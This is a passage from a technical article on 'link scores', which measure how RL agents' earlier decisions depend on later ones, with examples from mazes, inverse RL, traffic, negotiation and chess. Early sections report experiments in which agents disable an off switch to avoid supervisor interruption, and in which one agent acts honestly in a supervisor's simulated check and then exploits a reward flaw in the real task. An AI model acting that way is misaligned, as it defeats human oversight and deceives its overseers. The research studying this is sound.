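Some agents never take the constraint into account, however long they train. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen action may differ from the one that takes effect, for example because a supervisor overrides it. They found that how an agent responds depends on how its learning algorithm estimates the value of the next state.

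Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, keep a table of estimated action values. When action A in state S has led to a reward R and a next state S′, they update the table by

$$Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\eta\,\big[R+\gamma\,Q(S',A')-Q(S,A)\big],$$

where η is the learning rate. The algorithms differ in the next action, A′, that they use in this formula. Langlois and Everitt consider two versions of Sarsa:

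- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in S′, even if a supervisor will override it.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, which also leaves the override out of account.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually takes effect in S′.

They also consider evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most total reward. An override that lowers that total therefore counts against any policy that encounters it.

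The two-state example with delayed rewards shows how much this matters for a link score. Moving to S₂ with A₂ earns 0.5. In S₂, A₂ earns another 2.5, while A₁ earns only 1. Suppose the agent has already learned these values, with separate estimates for each time step. Training then continues, but whenever the agent chooses A₂ in S₂, a supervisor replaces it with A₁.

| Learning algorithm | Expected reward in S₂ | Total for A₂ first | Total for A₁ first | First action | Score |
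|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | A₂ | 0 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | A₂ | 0 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | A₁ | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | A₁ | 1 |

Before the override, all four algorithms choose A₂ as their first action. Afterwards, they all face the same rewards and the same constraint, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa keep moving to S₂ for a reward they no longer receive. A researcher who retrained the agent with either of these two would miss a link that scores 1 for an optimal planner.

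These zeros depend on the old estimate of 2.5. Because A₂ no longer takes effect in S₂, its entry in the table never changes. If the researcher starts again with all entries at 0, A₂'s entry stays at 0, Q-learning uses the value of A₁ in S₂, and the score is 1. If the entries start at 10, as they might to encourage exploration, A₂'s entry stays at 10 and the score is 0 again. So two researchers could use the same algorithm and the same block and report opposite results.

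Langlois and Everitt avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that every action still takes effect now and then in every state. Under this assumption, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa end up with the policy that would be best if there were no overrides.

Their experiments agree with the analysis. In one environment, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off switch. Pressing the button is a set-up decision that lets the agent carry on past the point where the supervisor would have intervened. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa generally did not press it, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or an evolution strategy did.

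Another experiment distinguishes Empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

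Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to choose the real task and try to exploit it, so the supervisor stopped them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and earned a reward of 1. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the real task for a reward of 3. Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 of its training runs. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps, but not for the possibility that its current choice triggers one. This is usually enough for a link score, because the override applies to the later decision, after the earlier one has been made.

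Either of two changes makes Q-learning respond to the constraint. The researcher can leave out the forbidden action when the algorithm takes the highest estimate in the next state. In the example, choosing A₂ first is then worth 1.5, so the agent switches to A₁. The researcher can instead treat the block as part of the environment and record the action the agent chose. The agent then learns that choosing A₂ in S₂ earns only 1, and the old estimate of 2.5 falls.

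### What a retrained agent shows about the original one

Retraining produces a new network, so it can't show directly what the original would have done. A score from retraining reflects the training process, including its randomness. Two runs with identical settings can learn different strategies because their initial weights and exploration are random.

Suppose that 80% of training runs with an open door produce an agent that always fetches the key, and the other 20% produce one that never does. With the door blocked, 10% of runs still produce an agent that fetches it. The training process has a score of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Comparing one run of each kind can't give this value, because the result is 1 with probability 0.72, 0 with probability 0.26 and −1 with probability 0.02. The standard error of an average over n such pairs is 0.5/√n, which is about 0.22 for five pairs and 0.1 for 25.

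The calculation changes if the researcher wants to explain one particular network that fetches the key. That network fetches the key with probability 1, and agents retrained with a blocked door fetch it in 10% of runs, so the apparent score is 0.9. But a fifth of the runs with an open door would also fail to fetch the key. The researcher should therefore also retrain several agents without the constraint, to measure how much of the drop comes from retraining alone. Giving a constrained and an unconstrained run the same random seed, which fixes the run's chance events, helps only until the constraint changes what one agent does. After that, the two agents learn from different experience.

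The number of runs needed varies. Zabounidis and colleagues ran each of their settings with four seeds. In Craftax, one of their masked training methods earned a total reward of 38.1 (standard deviation 0.1) with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, and 28.7 (standard deviation 3.2) with a simpler network. A single decision, such as fetching a key, may vary more or less than total reward does.

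Results can also depend on when training stops. In the off-switch experiment, Langlois and Everitt saw individual runs of Virtual Sarsa move back and forth between strategies, probably because the learning rate stayed fixed. Masks can change how fast an agent learns. In a corridor task with closed doors, Zabounidis and colleagues' largest masked agent needed on average 63% of the training frames to reach a return of 1.0, and its unmasked counterpart needed 84%. If training had stopped at 70% of the frames, there would have been a gap in returns that later closed.

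Retraining therefore takes much more computation than replanning. For a 14-step route, five runs for each pay-off and five without any constraint come to 75 training runs, whereas replanning takes 15 plans. A researcher can reduce the number of runs by testing only the pay-offs that seem likely to matter. Another option is to avoid retraining by inferring the agent's reward from records of its behaviour and replanning with the inferred reward.

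## Can dependence be inferred from recorded behaviour alone?

Researchers often have records of an agent's behaviour but no way to retrain it or run its planning algorithm, as is usually the case with human experts. They can work around this with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the records to infer the reward the agent pursues. This works only if the agent's behaviour varies enough and the researcher already knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour.

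### Fitting a reward and planning with it

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the records as probable as possible. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a reward of 0 for every decision.
2. Plan the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, and compare how often it makes each decision with how often the decision occurs in the records.
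3. Raise the reward of decisions that are more common in the records than under the policy, lower the reward of those that are less common, and return to step 2 until the frequencies match.
4. Forbid the pay-off decision, plan again with the final reward, and subtract the new probability of the set-up decision from the original one.

Economists have long studied the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. An agent that maximises its reward usually has a single best action in each state, yet recorded choices look random. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists resolve this by assuming the agent knows something the researcher doesn't. In the standard model, each action comes with an extra random payoff at each step, which the agent sees before choosing the best action.

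If the random payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as those of a soft-optimal policy. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two models then produce the same distribution of records. Results from economics therefore also apply to soft-optimal agents.

### A test with simulated records

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tested the method on small versions of three kinds of environment: a maze with one key, ten randomly generated environments with three preparations each, and a road with five junctions. In each environment, they generated 10,000 runs of a soft-optimal agent, inferred a reward from the runs and used that reward to compute link scores. They repeated this with five random seeds and at several temperatures, which determine how much the agent's choices vary.

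The error in the scores was their mean squared difference from the scores under the true reward. The error in the reward itself was measured with the EPIC distance, which ignores the scale of a reward function and certain other differences that don't affect behaviour.

The inferred rewards and the scores became more accurate as the agent's choices varied more. But when the choices were almost completely random, the error in the reward jumped while the scores remained accurate. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez explain that recognising such a policy as random is enough to conclude that no decision is strategic. This is not quite right for soft planners, whose scores contain a remainder from counting routes even when reward has no influence, but that remainder is the same under the true and inferred rewards.

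A soft-optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by the temperature. Suppose two actions differ in value by 1 and the temperature is 1,000. The difference shifts the log-odds of the choice by 0.001, but an estimate from 10,000 recorded choices has a standard error of about 0.02. In units of reward, that is an error of 20 in a true difference of 1, so the inferred reward is mostly noise. The same error changes the probability of an action by only about 0.005, which hardly affects a score.

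This experiment tested the method under favourable conditions. The simulated agents were soft-optimal, as the method assumes, and the researchers gave it the true dynamics, discount factor and temperature. Even the traffic records came from a soft-optimal planner rather than from the simulated drivers in their other traffic experiment.

The method also takes much more computation than replanning with a known reward. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez updated each inferred reward 10,000 times and replanned for every update, so they shrank the environments. Rewards have been inferred at a much larger scale, though not for link scores. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences in Google Maps, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips.

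### Why the records have to contain variation

In a simple case, a researcher can calculate the score by counting runs, without inferring a reward. If a soft-optimal agent doesn't discount and its actions have certain outcomes, it in effect chooses among complete routes. Forbidding a decision removes some of these routes and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. For a set-up decision at the start of the route, the score is therefore

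$$P(\text{set-up}) - P(\text{set-up} \mid \text{the run does not contain the pay-off}).$$

In the maze with the invented lengths, suppose the agent has three routes. It can fetch the key and use the door in 14 steps, follow the winding path in 20, or fetch the key but not use the door, which takes 24. The table compares the ordinary agent with a "collector", which receives an extra reward of 6 for picking up the key. Both have a temperature of 2, and the first three columns of numbers are averages over 10,000 runs.

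| Agent | Key and door | Winding path | Key, no door | Share with key, all runs | Share with key, runs without door | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,465 | 471 | 64 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Collector | 9,909 | 25 | 67 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Both agents nearly always fetch the key and use the door, so the evidence about their reasons comes from the few runs in which they don't. In runs where the agent doesn't use the door, the ordinary agent usually hasn't picked up the key either, but the collector usually has.

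At lower temperatures, these informative runs disappear. At a temperature of 1, the collector avoids the door in only about 1 run in 20,000. At 0.01, the temperature of the main maze experiments, both agents would take the same route in all 10,000 runs, so their records would be identical even though their scores would be almost exactly 1 and 0.

In the extreme case, an agent always takes the same action in a given state, and no number of recorded runs will show whether its earlier decisions depend on its later ones. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that many different rewards fit such behaviour. A constant reward fits because it makes every action optimal. Any reward that is positive for the observed action in each state and 0 for all others also fits.

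Counting runs is no longer enough if the agent discounts future rewards or if its actions have uncertain outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, some runs miss the door because of bad luck, and these are a poor guide to what the agent would have planned without the door. In either case, the researcher has to infer a reward and replan.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of a soft-optimal policy does not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, one can choose the value v(s) of each state freely. There is then exactly one reward function that produces both the policy and those values:

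$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

In the 10-by-10 maze with one key, the reward function consists of 800 numbers, one for each of the four actions in each of the 200 states. The policy has only 600 independent probabilities, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves 200 free choices in the reward function, one for each state.

Any two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal policy are therefore related by

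$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where Φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Researchers call this change *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains the potential of the state it leaves and pays the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over a whole route, the intermediate gains and payments cancel.

For example, in the maze without discounting, we can assign a potential of −6 to every state in which the agent holds the key, except at the target, and 0 to all other states. The shaped reward then adds a bonus of 6 for picking up the key and a penalty of 6 for reaching the target with it. Every complete route has the same total reward as before, so the ordinary agent's behaviour doesn't change.

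Someone who read only the inferred rewards might notice the bonus and mistake this agent for the collector, even though a penalty at the target cancels this agent's bonus but not the collector's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the likelihood of the records is the same for all of these rewards, so fitting the records more closely wouldn't help.

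### Why the score is the same for all of them

The link score requires only the policy that the agent would follow without the pay-off decision. That policy is the same for every reward that fits the recorded behaviour, so the score does not require the true reward.

To see why, let A_C(s) be the set of actions that the constraint leaves available in state s, with at least one in every state. Let Q_C and V_C be the values that a soft-optimal planner computes for the reward r under this constraint, so that

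$$V_C(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a\in A_C(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_C(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Now replace r with the shaped reward and add Φ(s) to every V_C(s). The new value of an action is

$$r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_C(s')+\Phi(s')]=Q_C(s,a)+\Phi(s).$$

The terms with Φ(s′) cancel, so the value of every available action in s rises by Φ(s). The formula for the state's value then gives a result that is also higher by Φ(s), so these values satisfy the equations for the shaped reward. With a discount factor below 1, they are the only values that do. The policy depends only on the difference between an action's value and the state's value, which doesn't change because both rise by Φ(s). The constrained policy is therefore the same for both rewards.

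Economists call a quantity *identified* if it takes the same value under every model consistent with the data. By this argument, the link score of a soft-optimal agent is identified, even though the agent's reward isn't. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) proves a closely related result, that an agent's behaviour after losing an action is identified as long as the remaining actions keep their rewards and transition probabilities.

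Kalouptsidi and colleagues' theorem doesn't quite cover the link score, however. Their model makes the same actions available in every state, so eliminating one removes it everywhere. In the maze, the agent could then never move right, whereas the link score forbids moving right only in front of the door. The proof above allows a different set of actions in each state, so it covers the link score for soft-optimal agents. Their theorem is more general in another respect, since it also allows random payoffs that don't follow the Gumbel distribution.

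### Forbidding a step is not the same as blocking a path

Two natural ways to model a blocked door are to forbid the step through it, or to let the agent attempt the step but keep the agent in place. The second changes the transition dynamics, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues confirm an earlier finding that behaviour after such a change is generally not identified.

Their condition for an exception is strict. If F_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and J is any fixed reference action, then

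$$(I-\gamma F_a)(I-\gamma F_J)^{-1}$$

has to stay the same for every action a. A door that leaves the agent in place changes the matrix for only one action, moving right. If J is one of the other actions, the expression for moving right changes and the condition fails.

Suppose the true reward in the maze is −1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. If the state just beyond the door has a potential of about −3.03 and every other state has a potential of 0, the shaped reward is −1 + 3 = 2 for stepping through the door and about −4.03 for the next step. The two steps together are worth as much as before, so the shaped reward fits the records as well as the true one.

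If the researcher forbids the step, the agent takes the winding path under both rewards, and at a low temperature the score for fetching the key is almost 1. If the researcher instead makes the step leave the agent in place, the true reward gives −1 for every attempt, and the agent still takes the winding path. The shaped reward gives 2 for every attempt, and the agent never has to take the step with a negative reward that used to follow. Trying the door forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, so the agent fetches the key to keep trying the door, even though it never opens, and the score is almost 0.

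The form of a penalty also affects whether behaviour can be identified. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that behaviour is identified if the researcher adds a fixed amount to an inferred reward, for example by lowering the reward for using the door by 5. It is generally not identified if the researcher doubles the inferred reward or replaces it with a chosen number, because different rewards can fit the recorded behaviour and the result then depends on which one the algorithm found. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez could safely replace the reward with minus infinity because, for their soft planner, this removes the action altogether.

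Such errors can reverse a prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two versions of a model of how American farmers use their land. One set certain costs of switching between uses to zero, and the other estimated them with the help of land prices. Both predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, which can be identified from the farmers' recorded choices. The response to a change resembling a tax on fertiliser cannot be identified this way, and the first version predicted a 32% increase in cropland while the second predicted a decrease.

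A researcher who needs to change the dynamics can look for more information about the reward. Knowing that every step in the maze carries the same penalty, for instance, rules out the shaped reward above. The researcher can also observe the agent in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that records from two sufficiently different environments, or from two different discount factors, determine a soft-optimal agent's reward up to a constant, provided the reward stays the same.

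### What the researcher has to know in advance

The proof assumes that every available action sometimes occurs in the records. If an agent with the key never turns away from the door, the records don't show how good turning away would be. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general result that rewards that fit the records can differ by shaping, and can also differ by any amount on decisions the agent never makes. Removing the pay-off may force the agent to make those decisions.

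The researcher also has to know the transition dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that one can estimate them from long records by counting how often each decision leads to each next state, but this again requires every decision to occur in the records.

The discount factor is harder to obtain, and a wrong value can leave no trace in the fit. Take the ordinary agent from the table, which doesn't discount, and suppose that it reaches the door 10 steps after the fork with no other choices on the way. If p is the probability that it goes through the door once it stands there with the key, forbidding the door multiplies the odds of fetching the key by

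$$(1-p)^{\gamma^{10}}.$$

With the correct discount factor of 1, the score is 0.83. Assuming 0.99 gives 0.77 from the same records, and assuming 0.9 gives 0.17. For each discount factor, some reward reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly.

The temperature doesn't appear in this formula. If the researcher assumes twice the true temperature, the inferred rewards double and the policies stay the same. So the researcher doesn't need to know the true temperature, as long as they use the same temperature for fitting and replanning and don't restrict the reward in other ways.

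The form of the randomness matters. Suppose an agent always plans the fastest route but slips and takes the other option 5% of the time, both at the fork and at the door. In 10,000 runs, it uses the door 9,025 times on average, takes the winding path 500 times, and fetches the key without using the door 475 times. A researcher who treats the agent as soft-optimal calculates a score of 0.95 − 475/975 = 0.46. The true score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, because if the agent knew that the door was blocked, it would plan to take the winding path and go for the key only when it slipped. For any policy in which every action has a positive probability, some reward makes the soft-optimal model fit perfectly, so the researcher can't detect the wrong assumption from the fit either.

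### When the model of the agent is wrong

No simple model describes human decisions exactly, so anyone who applies this method to people has to expect such errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that none of the standard models of behaviour is robust to even slight errors in the discount factor or the transition dynamics. In the worst case, a small error leads to a very different inferred reward. Small errors don't always change link scores much. In the example above, assuming a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 1 lowered the score by only 0.06. But there is no guarantee that the change will be small, and people may not discount by a constant factor at all. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate of discounting falls with delay, describes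 people better.

According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that learning the planner and the reward together from the records always allows degenerate solutions, even if the learning algorithm prefers simple explanations. One example is a planner that produces the observed policy in every environment. It fits the records perfectly, but like a network with fixed weights, it has a link score of 0 for any two decisions in different states. Ruling it out requires either an assumption about the planner or an experiment.

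The researcher can also be wrong about which options the agent had. If the door was already blocked during the recorded runs but the researcher believes it was open, the algorithm will infer that the agent strongly dislikes going through it. Skalse and Abate cite research by Freedman and colleagues in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.

Limits on the agent's overall behaviour cause a related problem. Suppose a robot is allowed to spend only a tenth of its time in a corridor but would otherwise spend more. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when such a limit affects the agent's behaviour, the rewards that fit that behaviour can differ by more than shaping. One of them may represent the limit as a penalty for being in the corridor. If the researcher then removes a later decision that made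 the corridor useful, the limit may no longer matter, but the penalty remains in the inferred reward and distorts the new plan.

In large environments, researchers can't estimate a separate reward for every decision, so they usually assume that the reward has a simpler form. This narrows the range of rewards that fit the recorded behaviour. But according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), a wrong form can bias the estimated reward and invalidate conclusions about what would happen under other conditions, such as a restricted set of actions.

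### Several agents that respond to one another

The result for removed actions does not hold in general when there are several agents. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017) argue in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* that counterfactual behaviour in such games is not identified, even for changes under which a single agent's behaviour would be identified. Their example is two firms deciding whether to enter a market.

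When two firms compete, each firm's behaviour is part of the other's environment. If a researcher removes one of a firm's later options and its competitor knows this, the competitor may change its plans too. The firm then faces different transition dynamics, and the effect of that change depends on which of the reward functions that fit the recorded behaviour is the true one. A game may also have several equilibria, combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and the records don't determine which one the firms would reach after the option is removed.

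Kalouptsidi and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that finding a player's best response is an ordinary single-agent problem if the opponent's strategy stays fixed. For a soft-optimal chess player, one could therefore infer from the records how an earlier move depends on a later one against an opponent who plays as before. The records would not determine the player's score against an opponent who knows that the later move is unavailable and exploits this.

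## What have the scores shown about agents whose workings are hidden?

The clearest results come from mazes, where the agent's workings were not hidden. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez knew the map, the reward and the planning algorithm, so they could check by eye whether a score was right. Their traffic simulation is a harder case, because the behaviour of the traffic as a whole is difficult to work out from the rules each driver follows.

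### Keys and doors

The scores for a route through a maze form a square table, or matrix. If the rows are earlier decisions and the columns are later ones, both in route order, each column shows which earlier decisions the agent made for the sake of one later decision, and each row shows what one decision was for. The diagonal pairs each decision with itself, so its high scores are uninformative. In the maze with one key, the links from fetching the key to going through the door appear in the first two rows of the ninth column.

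Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also tested two mazes, each with two keys. In one, each key opens the door to its own shortcut. The scores linked each key to its own door but not to the other key or the other door. The other maze has only one shortcut, and the agent needs both keys to use it. Here the scores linked the two keys to each other.

Some invented lengths show where these results come from. Suppose that the path without shortcuts takes 40 steps and that each key adds 4. If each key opens a door that saves 10 steps, an agent that fetches both arrives after 28. When one of the doors is blocked, the agent leaves that door's key behind and still fetches the other, for a trip of 34 steps. Now suppose that a single door needs both keys and saves 10 steps. The trip with both keys takes 38 steps, but fetching only one key would make it 44, so an agent that can't get one of them ignores the other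 too. For an optimal planner that passes the keys one after the other, the scores are as follows:

| Set-up and pay-off | Two keys, two shortcuts | Two keys, one shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| First key → second key | 0 | 1 |
| First key → its door | 1 | 1 |
| Second key → its door | 1 | 1 |
| First key → the other door | 0 | no such door |
| Second key → the other door | 0 | no such door |

In the maze with one shortcut, the score from the second key to the first is 0 because the agent already has the first key when it turns off to get the second. The score is also 0 for the swapped decisions in the two-state example.

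The matrix doesn't show how one decision helps another. Suppose the first key opened a cupboard containing the second key, and only the second key opened the door. The first key would then make it possible to get the second, which it doesn't do in the maze with one shortcut. But the scores would be the same in both mazes, because losing any later decision would again make the earlier ones pointless. An observer has to look at the transition dynamics to tell the mazes apart.

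The matrix doesn't identify the door either. If the door leads into a corridor one cell wide, blocking any step in the corridor makes the key as useless as blocking the door does. The key then has the same score towards going through the door as towards each step in the corridor, so an observer needs the map to tell which step goes through the door.

### A road closure for simulated drivers

For their traffic experiment, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez used the simulator UXsim. They treated all the drivers as one planner and studied the planner only by intervening.

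All drivers enter the network by the same road and want to reach the same exit. They can take the main (arterial) road or a highway that runs alongside it. The main road has ten junctions, J1 to J10, each with an on-ramp to the highway. Every road segment has a length of 1,000. The speed limit is 20 on the highway and about 19.1 on the main road. When the roads are empty, the main road's ten segments take about 524 units of time. The highway route takes 550 because the on-ramp adds an eleventh segment.

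If the last segment of the main road is closed, every driver has to switch to the highway somewhere, and on empty roads it is best to switch immediately. Leaving the main road at J1 takes 550 units, compared with about 570 at J9 and about 572 at J10. The researchers chose this network to measure the drivers' *planning horizon*, which is how far ahead they take later decisions into account, because a driver with a long horizon has a reason to switch early.

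The simulation ran for 50,000 time steps, and the researchers closed the segment after J10 at step 10,000. At each junction, they counted the vehicles that stayed on the main road and those that left it. They used the average rates to calculate the share that stayed before and after the closure. The link score for a junction is the drop in this share. The set-up is staying on the main road at that junction, and the pay-off is staying on it at J10.

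The score at J10 itself was 1, by definition. The next highest score was at J9, where the share of drivers who stayed fell by 25 percentage points. The score at J1 was clearly negative, which means more drivers chose the main road there than before.

For comparison, the researchers used reinforcement learning to find the routing with the shortest average travel time for all drivers. Apart from J10, the only link in this routing was at J1, nine junctions before the closure. They concluded that the simulated drivers respond rather short-sightedly to changes in traffic.

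The 25 percentage points refer to the drivers who reach J9. If nearly all of them stayed on the main road before the closure, about three quarters still did afterwards and had to leave at J10. So even at J9, one junction before they had to leave, most of the remaining drivers may not have changed their route.

### Why more drivers chose a road that no longer led to the exit

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez attribute the negative score at J1 to congestion on the main road, which the closure relieved. The main road is only about 26 units faster than the highway when both are empty, so a delay of that size cancels its advantage. In their account, avoiding the main road is the set-up decision, and it depended on other drivers being able to continue past J10.

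The vehicle counts support only part of this explanation. If the same number of drivers arrive and a larger share choose the main road at J1, the first segment of that road carries more traffic, so any relief must have come further along.

Another possible explanation is a queue on the last stretch of the highway, which all traffic has to use after the closure. If the queue reaches back along the highway, drivers can overtake part of it by staying on the main road and joining the highway late. A larger share of drivers would then choose the main road at J1, and they would leave it at the last few junctions. Drivers who plan perfectly would do the same, so the pattern wouldn't be a sign of short-sightedness. Travel times on each segment before and after the closure would show which explanation is right.

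### What one closure shows about planning horizon

The optimal routing is a problematic benchmark for the drivers' foresight. It minimises everyone's average travel time, and Hüyük and Doshi-Velez note that the drivers could achieve it only by cooperating. Each simulated driver chooses a route individually. On empty roads, leaving at J9 takes about 20 units longer than leaving at J1, so a delay of 20 units on the first on-ramp or the early part of the highway would make the two equally fast. Far-sighted drivers who care only about their own travel time might therefore spread out over several junctions. A better benchmark would be the routing such drivers would settle into.

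A crowd's decisions at distant junctions can also be linked without any foresight. The negative score at J1 connects decisions nine junctions apart, and the researchers call it a long-horizon effect. Drivers at J1 can produce it without thinking about J10, simply by responding to current delays, which already reflect what other drivers are doing further along the road. The score measures how much the behaviour at J1 depends on J10, and this dependence may have developed through many rounds of trial and reaction.

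The experiment was a single run with one closure, so anything else that changed between the first 10,000 steps and the remaining 40,000 also affects the scores. If the roads were empty at the start, for example, the shares before the closure include a period of little congestion. A second run without the closure would show how much the shares change anyway, and repeated runs with different random seeds would show how much they vary by chance.

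The drivers probably had enough time to adapt. The simulator was set to update route choices every 500 time units, so at least 80 updates followed the closure. If each update replaces half of the old preferences, as its weight of 0.5 suggests, less than 0.1% of the preferences from before the closure would remain after ten updates.

Closing other segments would test the drivers' planning horizon more directly. If drivers look only one junction ahead, they should respond mainly at J4 when the segment after J5 is closed, and at J6 when the segment after J7 is closed. If they always responded as far back as J1, that would suggest a long horizon or a queue that spreads along the whole road.

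### Chess, healthcare and crisis negotiation

Hüyük, Doshi-Velez and their two co-authors present two uses of the score in the 2026 conference version of their paper, explaining agents whose workings are hidden and making advice safer to follow. This version covers chess, healthcare and crisis negotiation as well as mazes and traffic. The 2025 version listed a third use, characterising planners outside reinforcement learning, such as the crowd of drivers.

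Negotiation produces strategic links when a party has to make a concession that pays off only after later concessions. Three of the four authors also worked on a negotiation game that shows how this happens, presented in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The game is based on interviews with frontline negotiators and on earlier studies of humanitarian and climate negotiations. Players take turns proposing deals, which consist of commitments that nobody can withdraw. Rewards come only at the end and depend on which goals the commitments have fulfilled. Some goals are linear, so half of the required commitments give half of the value, while others are all-or-nothing.

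Suppose a goal is worth 6 to a player and requires two commitments, each of which reduces the player's payoff by 2. If the goal is linear, each commitment adds 3, for a net gain of 1. A player who plans ahead makes the first commitment whether or not the second is available, so the score from the first to the second is 0. If the goal is all-or-nothing, the player gains 2 overall by making both commitments but loses 2 by making only one. The player then makes the first commitment only if the second is available, so the score is 1.

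One method Benac and colleagues tested, called "myopic", values a position as if the game ended there. A player using it would refuse the first commitment towards the all-or-nothing goal, because that commitment brings a loss on its own. The score would then also be 0, since the probability of the first commitment is 0 with or without the second. A score of 0 can therefore mean either that a decision is worthwhile by itself or that the player never makes it, and only the original probability shows which.

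No single method was best in every game tested. The myopic method suits games in which progress is gradual. A method that assumes the worst about what other players will do accepts short-term losses more readily, which helps when those losses lead to a later gain.

### Future moves inside a chess network

Another way to study dependence is to find a network's internal representation of the later decision, change that representation and see what happens to the earlier decision. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with the chess engine Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They used only the network, which processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. Without the search, it still reaches a rating of more than 2600 on the chess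 website Lichess.

In one test position, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it, and then checkmates with a rook on h4. The knight move is a set-up decision because losing the knight gains White nothing unless the rook move follows. The question is whether the network chooses the knight move because it has found the rook move or because the position resembles others in which such sacrifices work.

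The network keeps separate activations (internal numbers) for each of the 64 squares. For every position, the researchers made a copy with one small change, such as an extra piece. They selected changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker version of the network. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed copy, a technique called *activation patching*. If patching a square makes the correct move less likely, the network was using information stored at that square.

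The square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each position reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. This comparison left out the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

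They also found that one attention head, a part of the network that copies information between squares, often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. The head uses 4,096 numbers to determine how much information passes between each pair of squares. Setting the number for this connection to 0 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the positions. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to 0 together had a much smaller effect.

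The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple model for predicting a piece of information from a network's activations. It predicted the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

These results apply to a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In 83% of these, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in positions without this overlap. The researchers claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and it may well choose most of its moves without doing so.

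### Altering a represented move and forbidding it

Patching the activations for h4 and forbidding the rook move can both make the knight move less likely, but they are different experiments. If a planner is told that a move is forbidden, it can search for another way to win. Patching mixes information from two different positions halfway through a calculation, without marking any move as unavailable, and only the network's remaining layers can adjust to the change.

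Suppose White could also give checkmate with the rook on h5. Forbidding the move to h4 would then leave the knight sacrifice as good as before, so an optimal planner with no other winning first move would still play it and have a score of 0. Patching h4 could still make the knight move much less likely if the network had found only the checkmate on h4. Conversely, if the network stores the rook move in several places, patching one of them may have little effect even though the knight move depends entirely on the rook move.

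The link score also describes a planner, which for a trained network includes the training process, while patching describes one finished network in one position. Patching can detect dependence even when the weights are fixed, because it changes the information inside the network. With fixed weights, blocking a later decision always gives a score of 0.

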